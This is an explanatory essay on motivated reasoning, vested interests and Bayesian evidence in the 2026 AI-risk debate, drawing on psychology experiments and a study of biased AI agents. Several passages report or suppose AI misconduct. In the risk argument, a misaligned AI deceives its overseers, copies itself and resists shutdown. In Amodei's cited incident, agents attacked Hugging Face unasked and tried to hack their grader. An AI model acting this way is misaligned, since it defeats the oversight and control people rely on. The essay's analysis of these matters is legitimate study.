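# Motivated reasoning and vested interests in arguments about AI risk

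## What the accusations of bias about AI risk say

Motivated reasoning is the mostly unconscious tendency to reach the conclusion one has reason to want. The reason is usually a stake, which is anything a person could gain or lose if a belief is accepted, such as money, a career, status or membership of a group. Both come up constantly in arguments about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. Nobody can yet check the forecasts against the outcome, and many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that sell them, so a good part of the debate is about the participants' motives. Those who play down the danger are accused of protecting an industry, and those who warn of it are accused of promoting a product, a cause or a set of rules.

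In September 2026 these accusations moved from specialist circles into national politics. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned in a series of posts accusing AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from offering its shares to the public. Axios also pointed out that prominent figures in AI had been giving similar odds for years. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and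 Elon Musk responded favourably. On 23 September Amodei and Altman took the warning to the United Nations Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quoted Altman as saying there, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

An Associated Press story by Garance Burke, which ran as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), then suggested two possible motives for the companies' warnings: political goals before the American midterm elections, and the money that the labs and their investors stood to make from stock-market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Neither reply settles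 much about the companies' motives, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both had also released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace.

President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. In posts quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, accused Amodei of "pretending" to be an angel, and asked why AI firms would want regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that he said includes former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

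These attacks are hard to reconcile. If the rules would ruin the companies, greed is a poor explanation for why the companies ask for them. A critic can respond with the regulatory capture claim, that companies warn of danger to get rules that protect them from competitors, but this means giving up Trump's premise that the rules would be ruinous.

The opposite charge is that people who build AI or profit from its growth have a stake in denying its dangers, because safety rules can delay or forbid a product. Trump has a different kind of stake: Basu connects his enthusiasm to a booming stock market, a wave of data-centre construction and a race with China that America is winning. All these interests favour what one can call the reassurance narrative, which holds that little regulation is needed because AI risk is exaggerated or because caution would hand victory to China.

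In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to trace where the "psyop" story came from. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword search, picked out dozens of accounts promoting the story, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, each of which spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to industry-backed political groups or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. Johnston grants that the safety groups are well funded too, and concludes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". This is decent evidence that people with industry ties pushed the story hard. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because either a planned campaign or many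 annoyed people acting separately would likely produce a sudden burst of posts after a viral resignation. Since Johnston chose the accounts for promoting the story, the sample also cannot show what share of all sceptics have a stake.

One can state the argument for AI risk without mentioning anybody's motives. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and Amodei reports that AI now does a growing part of the building, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Developers cannot yet reliably make a system pursue the goals they intend, which is known as the alignment problem. A capable system with the wrong goals could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown, because it could not achieve its goals once switched off. If such systems became more capable than people generally, people could permanently lose control, and most or all of them could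 die. Amodei's main example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months, but a sceptic can accept that the incident happened and reject the extrapolation. The argument also does not establish a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

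### Five things that "bias" can mean

Accusers in this dispute tend to say that a warning, or a reassurance, is "convenient". That word covers at least five different situations.

The simplest accusation is lying, which means saying something one does not believe. An executive would be lying if they privately thought talk of extinction was nonsense but repeated it to diplomats to lift the share price, or if they privately feared the next model but told a legislature it was harmless.

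People engaged in motivated reasoning believe what they say. Suppose an engineer's shares will be worth millions if her company goes public on time. She reads a study in which a model deceived its testers, and she checks the methods line by line until she finds a flaw. If the study had found the model honest, she would have read only the summary. She believes her criticism, and the flaw may well be real. A safety researcher whose next grant depends on AI risk looking severe can treat a reassuring study the same way.

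People often use "confirmation bias" as another name for motivated reasoning, but confirmation bias is favouring evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. The two usually occur together, since most people would like to have been right. But a man who decided ten years ago that AI will kill everyone can show confirmation bias without motivated reasoning if he hates the conclusion and gains nothing from it, yet still counts every new incident as proof and every quiet month as a sign that disaster is coming. Giving him a stake in the opposite view might even make him more accurate.

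Funders and employers can also slant a debate without changing anyone's mind, by selecting who gets heard. Suppose a hundred economists study AI regulation honestly and ten of them conclude that it does more harm than good. If an industry group hires those ten and gives them a research budget and a press office, the public will hear more from them than from the other ninety. A foundation that pays only for work on extinction slants the debate in the other direction. Interviewing the ten economists about their motives would not reveal the slant, because their views are sincere and the slant comes from the group's choice of whom to hire.

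Finally, a belief can benefit someone by accident. According to ABC News, Trump has called the talk of risk a hoax designed to help China. Chinese developers might well gain if American companies slowed down, but that would not show that anyone in San Francisco warns of extinction for that reason, or that the warning spread because of it. Almost any belief about an industry this large will be worth money to somebody. Explaining a belief by its benefit requires separate evidence for what this subject calls a functional claim, that people tell a story, or that the story persists, because it benefits someone.

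Once the five kinds of charge are separated, the September accusations look less alike. Trump's word "pretending" is a charge of lying. Sacks made roughly the same charge when he suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported. Charges like these need evidence such as a private message, a payment or a plan. The phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is mostly a charge of selection, that rich donors fund many people with the same message, and Johnston's account of the backlash is largely the same charge against the other side. Shoker's complaint concerns the effect of extinction talk on public attention, and it could be correct even if everyone involved were sincere and clear-headed.

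The confusion does practical damage when people answer one charge with a reply to another. Axios quoted Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". If true, that answers the charge of lying but not the charge of motivated reasoning, which presupposes that the speaker is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) separates the two charges. He grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, and still notes that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Other critics list several motives at once. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, explained the bleak talk of AI chief executives as part fundraising, part self-justification, part audience engagement and a little ego. A list that long is hard to refute, and for that reason it does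 not explain much. The same article allows that the executives could simply be honest.

### What a motive does to a claim

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim false because of where it came from. A chief executive might warn of extinction, or promise that a product is safe, purely to sell shares and still be right.

Motives still matter, because most people cannot inspect an AI system for themselves and have to rely on testimony, and a speaker's stake in the matter changes how much their testimony is worth. Two terms from probability theory help explain how. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it measures how far the evidence should move belief.

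In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 new AI systems are dangerous, and the head of the company that built each system decides whether to issue a warning. Company heads issue warnings for 90% of the dangerous systems and, because a warning makes a product sound powerful, for 60% of the harmless ones. That gives 18 true warnings and 48 false ones, so a person who hears a warning should believe that the system is dangerous with a probability of 18 in 66, or about 27%. This is only a little higher than the prior of 20%, because a warning is only 1.5 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 1.5).

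Suppose the warnings came instead from inspectors who gain nothing by warning, and who warn about 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones. There would be 18 true warnings and 8 false ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 9, and the probability of danger after a warning would rise to about 69%. The inspectors and the company heads use the same words about the same systems, and the probabilities differ only because the inspectors are less likely to warn about a harmless one.

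If a company head warns about every system, the warning has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and a listener who put the chance of danger at 20% should still put it at 20%. The genetic fallacy amounts to treating such uninformative testimony as evidence for the opposite. A warning would be evidence against danger only if companies were more likely to warn about harmless systems than about dangerous ones. That could happen, since a firm with a truly alarming product might keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, but anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it. Likewise, if a company head calls every system safe, the reassurance is not evidence of either safety or danger.

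In real disputes, the 90% and the 60% are unknown. Estimating them means asking what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different, and the answer depends on the stage at which bias entered the argument.

An argument about AI risk goes through five stages. First, someone weighs the evidence and may do so with bias. Second, an employer or a donor decides whether to pay for the argument to become a paper, a report or a campaign. Third, the argument spreads. Coxon's thread had drawn 173 million views by late September, by Johnston's count, and the meaning of such claims shifted as they spread. Axios observed that inside a lab a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside heard a safety alarm. Fourth, a community begins to treat the claim as something its members know. Fifth, a company uses the claim in a pitch to investors or a politician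 uses it in a speech. Evidence about one stage does not automatically apply to the others. For instance, proof that a company used a warning to sell shares would not show how the researcher who first gave the warning arrived at it.

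## How a stake in the answer shapes one person's judgement

Psychologists have studied the first of those five stages, one person weighing the evidence, far more than the other four. Much of the field still uses the account in Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It distinguishes people with an accuracy goal, who want the right answer whatever it is, from people with a directional goal, who want a particular answer. Kunda argued that both groups really do reason, but that a directional goal affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her good marks more easily than her bad ones, comes up with a theory of why her personality suits academic life, and concludes that she will succeed. She does not notice that a different wish would have brought different marks to mind, so her reasoning seems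 honest to her, and she keeps what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, called an "illusion of objectivity".

On this account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer. Often they can't, and they accept the unwelcome answer. A stake should therefore matter most where a decent case can be made for either side, as it can for most forecasts about advanced AI. An engineer with shares in her company cannot easily convince herself that a model passed a test it failed, but she could more easily convince herself that the failure is weak evidence about the models of 2030.

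Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who worked on an American intelligence programme about bias before turning to AI alignment in 2022, applied this research to AI risk in 2026. Herd argues that the brain learns from reward which thoughts to pursue. People find it slightly unpleasant to think that they may have been wrong and may have to rework everything built on the mistake, so their attention moves elsewhere before they have properly considered the possibility. Herd says this can happen when they frame a question, select evidence, evaluate it or remember it.

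### Framing the question and choosing what to read

Framing is the point with the least evidence. Herd looked for experiments on how it shifts belief on questions of this complexity and found none close enough to use. Kunda's remark about rules of inference at least suggests how it could work. "Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence" is a respectable rule, and so is "prove a dangerous thing safe before building it". Someone who hopes AI is harmless will tend to think of the first, and someone committed to the alarm will tend to think of the second. The choice settles who carries the burden of proof before anyone has looked at a single experiment. (Asking what must go wrong for a disaster, or what must go right to avoid one, is a framing choice too.)

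Reading is much better studied. In the usual experiment, a participant states an opinion or makes a decision, then chooses from a list of articles, typically two that support that opinion or decision and two that oppose it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 300 such comparisons and found that, on average, people preferred the supporting material by 0.36 of a standard deviation. A standard conversion gives an odds ratio of 1.92, which *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* expresses as 1.92 supporting pieces for every opposing one. Albarracín saw the same result as good news, telling the University of Illinois News Bureau that people look at the other side about one time in three.

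The preference varied a lot around this average. It was about twice as strong on issues tied to people's values (0.51) as on other issues (0.24), and Frimer (2017) puts it at 0.46 for political issues. It was also stronger in people who lacked confidence in their view than in people who were sure of it, which fits the idea that the preference was protective. It disappeared when the articles on offer looked poor.

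The preference for agreeable material even reversed, to −0.39, when the opposing material was more useful for some task, such as preparing for a debate. That figure rests on only 11 of the 300 comparisons, but it is relevant to a field where so many people debate each other. A lobbyist who has read every paper on AI deception, or a safety campaigner who has read every sceptic, may have done so in order to answer them, so reading widely on the other side is weaker evidence of an open mind than it seems.

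Hart and colleagues found no sign that unpublished null results had inflated the average. The larger worry is that 84% of the samples were university students and 86% of the comparisons came from laboratories. People who follow AI for a living have already come across most of the main arguments, so selection probably affects which arguments they consider at length more than which ones they encounter.

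### Judging the evidence and remembering it

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) tried hard to get students to judge political arguments fairly, then measured how far the students fell short. They asked 126 students in one experiment and 136 in another for their views on gun control or affirmative action. Each student then rated the strength of four arguments for the policy and four against. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to others.

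Most students still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. A hidden timer showed that students who knew a lot about politics, or who felt strongly, spent four to seven seconds longer on an unwelcome argument than on a welcome one, an increase of 25 to 50%. Across all students, the gap was only a second or two and could have been chance. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts, about two and a half per argument. They had more thoughts about unwelcome arguments, and nearly all the extra ones were attacks.

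This result contrasts with the more hopeful part of Kunda's review, which described experiments where people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes if they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would be expected to justify their judgements. But those people had no reason to prefer one answer, whereas Taber and Lodge's students had a preference that a similar warning was not enough to cancel.

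Extra scrutiny is not bad reasoning in itself, as an experiment with a famous logic puzzle shows. Four cards show A, K, 3 and 8, and the rule to test is that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right cards to turn over are the A and the 8, because only a vowel paired with an even number can break the rule. People commonly turn over the 3, which cannot break it. In 2002 Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave some participants rules of the same form that those participants had reason to hope were false. One rule implied that the participant would die young, and another that an unflattering stereotype about the participant's group was true. About half of these people chose the right cards, compared with roughly 15% of people given a rule that did not threaten them.

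So the threatened participants reasoned better than the comfortable ones, just as an engineer with shares may find a real flaw in a frightening study. The harm comes from errors that go unnoticed in studies nobody wanted to criticise. The laboratory effect may also be less consistent in politics. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015) used a version of the card task around the 2012 American presidential election, and the results depended on a combination of factors, including the participants' ideology and which winner the claim predicted.

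The evidence is weakest for biased memory, although Kunda's theory relies on it heavily. Herd reads the experiments as showing that people remember arguments for their own side up to about 10% better, sometimes no better, and in some cases worse. Most of these experiments prompt people to recall arguments they saw earlier. Someone thinking about AI on a walk has no such prompt, so their judgement depends on which arguments come to mind. The thoughts that Taber and Lodge's students wrote down are a closer measure of this, and they were heavily one-sided. People may also remember the most irritating argument against their view better than the strongest one and then refute it easily, a bias that no recall test would detect.

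### Findings that did not hold up

Some of the most quoted results in this area have not held up well, including the claim that balanced evidence drives people further apart. Taber and Lodge did find this effect among the most knowledgeable third of their students, whose views were about 27% more extreme after they read the arguments on affirmative action. But they also reported that numerous earlier attempts to show the effect by measuring attitudes before and after had failed. The classic 1979 experiment on the death penalty had only asked people whether they felt their views had hardened.

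The backfire effect is a stronger version of the same idea, that correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. It became famous through experiments in 2005 and 2006 that put corrections into realistic news stories, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Wood and Porter looked for the effect on other topics in 2019 and mostly didn't find it. People resist unwelcome facts, but their beliefs usually move a little towards them.

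The claim that expertise makes bias worse comes partly from Taber and Lodge, whose knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75% of the time when they could pick. Dan Kahan and colleagues later reported that people who were good with numbers interpreted politically charged data in a more partisan way. According to Herd, those effects have not replicated. But knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce bias either, so this evidence doesn't support sceptics who call AI researchers too close to the subject, or researchers who treat that closeness as a safeguard. Taber and Lodge's results were also uneven, and came from comparing groups of about twenty students. In their first experiment, the least knowledgeable group was clearly biased about gun control.

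### An experiment about AI itself

Nearly all of this work concerns long-standing political disputes. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, ran the same kind of test about AI in two preregistered survey experiments with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults. Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to AI, then read a small table of invented results and said which of two options had done better.

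In the example about parking permits, one office had 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants, and the other had 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The second office did better because it satisfied 83% of its applicants, compared with 78% at the first, even though the first had more satisfied applicants in total. Some participants saw the options labelled only as municipality A and municipality B. Others saw the same numbers labelled as human clerks and an AI system, and Hemesath and Tepe varied which of them had the better record. A second example compared self-driving with conventional cars, and a third compared a computer program with psychiatric experts at predicting whether prisoners would reoffend.

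Attitudes to AI made no difference to people's answers when the tables had neutral labels, but made a large difference when they had the AI label. In the parking example, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and people whose attitudes opposed it were over 20 points less likely. Enthusiasts misread tables in which the humans had won, and people uneasy about AI misread tables in which the machine had won. The self-driving car example showed a similar pattern. In the reoffending example, people were less accurate when the numbers were unwelcome, but no more accurate when they were welcome.

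Wanting stricter regulation of AI mattered much less. It had no clear effect in the parking permit case and a doubtful one in the car case, but in the reoffending case it cut accuracy by up to 15 points when the result was unwelcome. Hemesath and Tepe suggest that AI regulation had not yet become a partisan issue on which people take cues from their party. That has been harder to say since September 2026, at least in the United States.

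This is the most direct evidence available that feelings about AI distort how people read plain numbers, and the neutral labels make the comparison strong. It has two weaknesses. First, participants got the parking table right only 52% of the time, which is about chance, so some of them were surely guessing. People who guess will naturally choose the answer they already expected, whether or not they want it to be true. Second, the tables concern how well AI does a job, and a person could misread them in AI's favour and still worry about extinction. Hemesath and Tepe found no substantial difference by education, which is one more reason to doubt that learning makes this bias worse.

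### Motives for dismissing the risk and for believing in it

None of these experiments shows which wishes influence people who argue about AI for a living. We have only lists of such wishes, written by people with stakes of their own.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of AI, gives the fullest list of motives for dismissing them. He points to researchers and executives whose careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on AI developing without obstruction. They may fear that any concession will lead to extra costs, a moratorium or a ban. He recalls that after he and a co-author wrote about deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers got in touch because they were worried about how the paper might affect the field's funding. That is good evidence that they were thinking about funding, though they could have believed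 the paper and still wished it unpublished. His comparison with tobacco and oil companies fits less well, because he says the oil companies knew better, which would mean they were lying rather than engaging in motivated reasoning.

Other motives are not financial. Yampolskiy cites Seth Baum's suggestion that the prospect of machines outperforming humans threatens people's sense of their own worth, which gives them a reason to reject it even if it is true. Herd adds the wish to look forward to a bright future, and dislike of the people who give the warnings. Herd admits to having been reluctant to engage with certain arguments because of feelings about the people who made them. An arrogant or hectoring campaigner can therefore make a sound argument harder to believe.

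Yampolskiy's survey covers the motives for alarm in less detail, mainly through insults from critics, who have called safety researchers "megalomaniacal" and accused them of "opportunism". The insults reflect a reasonable suspicion that people enjoy being among the few who see the most important danger in history. Herd describes a milder form of this motive, in which people see themselves as far-sighted or willing to face doom, and also names attachment to a theory and to a group. Herd lists career investments among the things that bias people in either direction. A researcher who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and whose friends and salary come from that work, would lose a lot by deciding that the danger was small.

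Almost everyone would prefer not to die, so believers as well as sceptics wish the danger were unreal, while the rewards of alarm go mostly to people who have already joined the cause. This difference between the lists doesn't show that the overall bias favours complacency. Dawson and colleagues' participants responded to a threatening rule by testing it harder, and a strong wish to live might just as well produce excellent criticism of the case for doom. A professional's salary and friendships also affect her every working day, while her possible extinction is abstract. The lists don't measure how strong any of these motives is, so they cannot settle which way the field as a whole leans.

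### How far small biases could add up

Most of the measured effects are modest. Herd's main argument is that they compound, because a person judges only the evidence they selected and later remembers only some of what they judged. To show how much this could matter, Herd gave each of the four points a factor by which bias multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion, as a likelihood ratio does for evidence. Herd counted all four points a second time to allow for the biases of the people one listens to, and did the calculation for four kinds of thinker.

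| Point at which bias enters | Very careful | Careful about selection | Typical | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Evaluating | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Remembering | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Others' framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Others' selecting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Others' evaluating | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
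| Others' remembering | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All eight multiplied | 1.56 | 2.87 | 9.01 | 63.5 |
| After Herd's correction | 1.39 | 2.31 | 6.61 | 44.8 |
| A fair 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

For the typical thinker the eight factors multiply to 9.01. Biases do not all push the same way, so Herd keeps only 70% of the excess over 1, using the formula 1 + 0.7 × (factor − 1). This gives 1 + 0.7 × 8.01, or about 6.61. If a fair reading of the evidence would leave someone at 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. The bias makes them 6.61 to 1, and 6.61 divided by 7.61 is just under 87%. (Herd's percentages drop the decimals; rounding would give 58%, 70%, 87% and 98%.)

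The correction gives inconsistent answers when the same bias is described from the other side. Suppose the typical thinker leans towards believing that AI is safe. Herd's formula leaves "dangerous" with a probability of about 13%. But a factor of 9.01 in favour of "safe" is a factor of 1/9.01, or 0.11, for "dangerous". Putting 0.11 into the formula gives 0.38, which leaves "dangerous" with 27%. Raising the factor to the power 0.7 removes the contradiction, because factors that multiply should shrink on a logarithmic scale. The typical thinker then ends up at about 82% instead of 86%, and the one in the echo chamber at about 95% instead of 97%. The results for the two more careful thinkers hardly change.

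The inputs are a bigger problem than the formula. Only four of the eight rows for the typical thinker are based on measurements: 1.9 for selecting (Hart and colleagues' odds ratio), 1.12 for evaluating, 1.1 for remembering, and 1.12 for others' evaluating. The last figure draws loosely on two meta-analyses of how a source's credibility affects people's judgement of its evidence. The framing factor and the 0.7 are guesses, and the other three rows for other people are rough copies of the person's own. With only the four measured rows, a fair 50% becomes 68% by Herd's correction, or 66% with the power.

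Even the measured numbers do not translate directly into odds. Someone who reads eight articles for a view and four against it has read two to one in its favour, but the effect on their belief depends on how persuasive the articles are. If each article shifts the odds by a factor of 1.1, the four surplus articles raise them by a factor of about 1.5. With a factor of 1.5 per article, the odds rise about fivefold. The rows also overlap, since a reader who never opens the opposing articles cannot judge them unfairly.

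Herd acknowledges most of this, calls the numbers very rough, and defends the compounding more than any particular figure. The compounding also seems the right lesson to take from the table. The second and third thinkers differ only in the two rows for selecting, their own and other people's, so by Herd's estimate the whole difference between 69% and 86% comes from what a person reads and hears.

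How far the same factor moves an estimate also depends on the starting probability. Suppose the fair estimate of an AI catastrophe were 10%, and two people had the typical thinker's bias (a factor of 4.66 with the power correction) in opposite directions. One would arrive at about 34% and the other at about 2%. Each would probably think the other unhinged, though neither would have lied or made a mistake large enough to notice.

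## Telling motivated reasoning from honest disagreement

Two people can disagree that widely without any bias. Most of the experiments described so far compared how people with opposite views reacted to the same evidence. But honest people with opposite views should react differently too, because they have more reason to doubt a study that contradicts what they already believe.

Suppose that 70% of safety studies are sound and get the right answer, and that the other 30% are no better than a coin toss. A new study reports that an AI system is safe. Before seeing it, one reader put the chance that the system is safe at 90% and another put it at 10%, and neither cares what the answer is. For the first reader, the chance of getting this report from a sound study was 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and from a flawed one 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. The probability that the study is sound is therefore 63 in 78, about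 81%. For the second reader, the figures are 7% and 15%, so the probability is only 7 in 22, about 32%. Both have correctly applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, and the second has good reason to spend longer looking for a flaw. Taber and Lodge's students, who looked for faults in unwelcome arguments, could have been doing much the same.

### Why stated beliefs can hide a motive

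In *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025), Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, considers an observer who knows only what people say they believe before and after seeing evidence. This observer can't identify a motivated reasoner of the kind Little describes, because there is always an unmotivated person with a different prior who would state exactly the same beliefs.

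The simplest case takes only a few lines. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, assumes that people want beliefs close to what the evidence supports, but also like believing some possibilities more than others. The best compromise is to multiply the unbiased probability of each possibility by e^v, where v measures how much the person likes believing it, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a claim that is either true or false, the rescaling cancels out of the odds. If m is the v for "true" minus the v for "false", taking logarithms gives:

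log(stated odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + m

The motive adds a constant, m, to the log odds, so an unmotivated person whose log prior odds were higher by m would get the same total for every likelihood ratio. The table below uses invented numbers for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. The motivated person's wish to believe the claim multiplies the odds by 4.

| Person | At the start | After an alarming incident (likelihood ratio 3) | After a reassuring study as well (likelihood ratio 1/6) |
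|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated, with an unbiased prior of 20% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Unmotivated, with a prior of 50% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Unmotivated, with a prior of 20% | 20% | 43% | 11% |

No further evidence would tell the first two people apart. The abstract of Little's earlier version, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, extends the result to multiple questions and to evidence that arrives over time. It also states the converse, that showing someone's beliefs fit Bayes' rule does not show that they had no motive. People who feel falsely accused tend to overlook this.

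The result depends on a model in which the motive acts exactly like a prior, so it doesn't show that motivated reasoning can never be detected. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) say that a motive of this kind is nearly impossible to detect with any study design, but that a motive which makes people ignore or forget unwelcome evidence does leave traces. Much of the bias in selecting and remembering evidence is of this second kind.

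The two kinds also differ in how long they last. A constant stops mattering once there is enough evidence. If people started at 20% and 50% and then saw evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000, they would end up at 99.6% and 99.9%. A filter can keep people apart indefinitely because it blocks the evidence that would bring them together. Nobody can collect decisive evidence about extinction from AI in advance, so even a constant can matter for as long as the argument lasts.

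### Measuring the prior or assigning the motive

One remedy is to measure priors separately, as Celniker and Ditto did in 2024. If two people start with the same prior, see the same evidence and still reach different conclusions, their priors can't be the reason. This method can therefore detect a motive that distorts how people handle new evidence, but it misses a motive that only shaped the prior. The motivated person in the table would tell a researcher "50%" and then update exactly as an honest person at 50% should.

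Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, applied the method to four AI agents, programs that can analyse data with little supervision. Yang first had each agent compare three propositions in pairs, 162 times per subject, to see which it rated more likely. The agents then analysed invented data whose numbers stayed the same while the labels changed. In the medical task, 20,000 patient records contained a real link between an exposure and throat cancer, but an analyst who adjusted for the wrong variables could make the link disappear. Yang labelled the exposure alcohol, Covid-19 vaccination or X.

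The agents found a harmful effect most often when they already rated one as likely (alcohol) and least often when they rated one as unlikely (vaccination), with X in between. The same ordering appeared in tasks about election fraud and military forecasts. Some agents also searched longer or chose different methods depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task. Yang counts this selective analysis as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. Under the definitions used here, it is closer to confirmation bias, because Yang measured what the agents rated as likely, not what they had reason to want. Still, the experiment shows that a pattern people usually attribute to wishes can appear even when there is no evidence of a wish.

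Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) controls for participants' prior beliefs. Participants first answer a question with a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the true answer is higher or lower, and judge whether the message comes from a reliable source. Since they thought both equally likely, a Bayesian would find either message equally credible. Participants nevertheless tended to trust the message that moved them towards what they wanted to believe. Thaler's model, also set out in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), treats the motive as an extra piece of evidence that the person adds each time news arrives. If a motive had affected the person's belief only once, their first number would already reflect it, and this test would miss it.

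The cleanest approach is to assign the motive at random, because the groups' priors are then alike on average. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree on the need to manipulate motives, but thinks earlier experiments had not done so cleanly. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski used random assignment in 2026. Little and Nunnari combined it with a test based on the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian who learns two facts ends up with the same belief whichever comes first, but someone who knows which side they are on before they read the evidence can filter it.

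Little and Nunnari had participants read four pieces of information about a real American ballot proposition and write an argument for or against it, with the side chosen at random. Among people who learned their side only after reading, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12%. Both groups had to write an argument, so the difference between the two gaps comes from the timing. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Little and Nunnari traced about half of that difference to the reading stage. Memory tests showed no significant difference.

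A companion experiment with 1,500 Democrats and Republicans used endorsements from politicians in place of the arguing task. It reproduced the usual signs of party bias. People rated reasons that fitted their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a reason did. But seeing the endorsement first made no difference, which is consistent with people sincerely trusting their party's judgement. The propositions were not strongly partisan, so the result may not carry over to abortion or immigration.

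Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists are more prone to this bias than voters, because they spend so much time arguing. That is a concern for the AI debate, where most of the prominent voices argue in public for a living. A press officer who receives the company's line before reading the research resembles the participants who knew their side in advance, as does a campaigner who joins before reading it. Someone who studied the evidence before taking a side is in a somewhat better position, though even the participants who learned their side late had a gap of 7%. People outside the laboratory also choose their sides, so whether someone studied the evidence first is only a clue to how biased they are.

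### Where the two sides part ways

People in the AI debate mostly disagree about predictions, whereas one might expect them to disagree about values if they wanted different outcomes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, and to break each argument into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The paper paired arguments from opposite sides, found about 7,500 pairs that truly conflicted, and looked for the root disagreements, which would remain if the others were resolved.

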